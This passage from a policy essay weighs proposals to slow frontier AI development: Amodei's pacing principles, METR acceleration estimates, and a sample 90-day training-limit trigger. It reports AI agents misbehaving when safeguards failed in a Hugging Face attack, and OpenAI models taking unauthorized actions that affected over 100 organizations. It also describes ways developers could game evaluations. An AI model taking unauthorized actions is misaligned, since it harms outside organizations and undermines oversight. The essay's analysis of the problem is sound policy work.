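Of the three plans, only Anthropic's includes a date for reconsideration, and all three leave the decision to the company concerned.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is between a third and a half of the doubling time measured before the recent acceleration. If the pace has since risen by a factor of 1.9, METR's best estimate for Anthropic, six weeks is between two-thirds and nine-tenths of a doubling time. The delay to the company's progress will be smaller because some research continued.

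This delay came nine months after Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, so a company may slow down without having promised to. But the delay was a much smaller step than the pledge had required. The old policy could have stopped training for as long as the safeguards remained inadequate, regardless of what competitors did.

### Slowing now or not at all

Amodei thinks preparation alone is no longer enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, he writes, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). One reason is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, as models begin to help build their successors. The other is that the Hugging Face attack showed how a group of agents can behave when safeguards fail. That attack did little damage, but he expects more capable systems to do far more if they behave the same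 way.

NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* summarizes the three steps he proposes instead of a halt: outside evaluators working inside each company, agreements between developers in democratic countries, and coordination with other governments, especially China's. He also suggests checkpoints, where a model that reached a certain level of ability could go no further until its developer showed that it met specific safety conditions. He considers a slower pace worthwhile only if companies use the time for safety work.

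His case shows a difference between AI and a vaccine. Preparing for AI may itself involve some slowing. In 1976 the government could make vaccine at full speed while it watched for more cases, without having to slow the virus. But the same engineers and computers can either improve AI models or make them safer, and Anthropic got some of its extra safety staff from the work it was delaying. And if safeguards take nine months to build and the danger is six months away, they will be ready in time only if something delays the danger.

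Some preparations, such as passing a law that authorizes a pause, locating large stocks of chips and rehearsing a shutdown, would hardly slow research. The argument for slowing now is strongest for safety research that needs access to the newest models and a lot of computing power.

In November Amodei proposed five principles for federal law. The first three are mostly preparation: assessing risks before each new training run, independent testing, and outside evaluators inside companies. But they would also let regulators ban the release of a model that tests found too dangerous. The last two concern using that preparation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, labels one a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people, and the other pacing the frontier. Congress could pass the first three while disagreeing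 about the last two.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) maintains that the chance of disaster depends on how people build and govern AI. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts more than he argues that things will go well if everyone does their job. If careful work isn't enough, a few extra weeks of it won't help much. Amodei's company also sells AI and had raised $81.3 billion from investors eleven days before the essay appeared, so it can probably afford a delay and the cost of complying with new laws better than smaller rivals can.

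President Trump has taken the opposite position. In September he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and "they want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". A lead that took years to build might be hard to recover, and a rival that agreed to slow down could cheat. These are serious objections to an American pause that China does not match.

These objections are weaker against a short pause, provided that the lead is long. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week pause would use up about a ninth of a 12-month lead, a quarter of a six-month lead, and a larger share of anything shorter. If the lead is as large as Trump believes, pausing is less risky. The objections are stronger against repeated pauses, and OpenAI already expects to need more pauses.

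Trump's refusal also applies more to slowing AI development than to preparing for a slowdown. The same week, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. If that agreement led to a way to check what each side was training, it would weaken his best argument against slowing down.

### A sample trigger

Neustadt and Fineberg wanted officials to answer the question "Which evidence would make us alter course to what?" They also wanted officials to publish the assumptions behind the answer, so people could compare them with later events. An answer for AI might look like this.

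| Part of the question | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| **What is the present course?** | Developers keep training. Outside evaluators review the two leading developers every three months, with access to unreleased models. |
| **What evidence would change it?** | After allowing for extra computing power and staff, models are improving at least twice as fast as in March 2024–October 2025. |
| **On which things?** | A fixed set of research tasks, including choosing what to study as well as writing code. |
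| **When?** | When two reviews in a row find this at both developers. |
| **Why?** | A doubled pace halves the time left to build safeguards. Repetition at a second company makes an error or a brief spurt less likely. |
| **To what?** | For 90 days, no developer starts a training run larger than its largest completed one. The limit then ends unless a new review supports extending it. |

In an earlier, less burdensome stage, a single finding at one company would lead to monthly reviews and a rehearsal of the limit, but not to the limit itself.

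METR's autumn result shows how easily the evidence could be ambiguous. The best estimate of 1.9 is just below the threshold of 2, and the interval around it extends well to either side. The developer would say that the test had not been met, and its critics would say that 1.9 was close enough. Counting only the best estimate would settle the argument, but a small change in the choice of tasks could then decide whether the whole industry stopped.

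The trigger could also fire too late. METR's review took 85 days, so two in a row would take 170. If the recent acceleration continued, the time horizon would grow between six- and twelvefold in that time. The limit also requires four separate findings, two at each company. As an illustration with invented numbers, assume each review has a 20% chance of missing a real acceleration and the errors are independent. All four reviews would then detect it with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the trigger would probably not fire at the first opportunity.

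Acting on one finding would be faster but would produce more false alarms. If each review has a 10% chance of wrongly reporting an acceleration, eight reviews a year give a 57% chance of at least one false alarm. That is tolerable if a single finding leads only to more frequent measurement, but not if it stops training across the industry. Requiring four findings would reduce the chance of a false alarm to one in 10,000 (0.1⁴) if their errors were independent, but all four could be wrong together if the same evaluators use the same flawed tasks at both companies.

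Developers could game the trigger as well. A company might keep its best model out of a review, train its models on tasks similar to those in the review, or refuse to admit the evaluators. The rule could treat a refusal as a positive finding, but an undisclosed model would be harder to detect. After one positive finding, every developer would know that a limit might be three months away and have a reason to start its largest training run immediately. Competitors might also want a limit on the leader, so if the second company's results could determine whether a limit applied, that company would have an incentive to make its own progress look faster.

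The remedy might not fit the problem either. Limiting the size of training runs would do little to stop AI from finding better algorithms through smaller experiments, which could keep a self-sustaining loop going. Limiting the use of AI in research would target the loop more directly, but it would be harder to verify and would interrupt safety research too. The trigger also measures speed rather than danger, a weakness it shares with the second-outbreak trigger for swine flu.

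Preparing for a slowdown can create pressure to start one. Since July, OpenAI has reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized actions. A company that monitors its models more closely will probably find more incidents even if the models behave no worse, just as closer surveillance in 1976 uncovered a vaccine side effect that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. Once a government has inspectors and the legal power to stop training, officials who don't use that power will have to defend their choice after every frightening report.

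A written trigger gives those officials a reason to wait, but they could also use it as an excuse not to act when they should. If they may act only when the pace has doubled, they could ignore a serious break-in at a company whose progress is slow. The sample trigger should therefore require the government to act when the conditions are met, but also let it act for other reasons if it publishes them and sets a date to review the decision.
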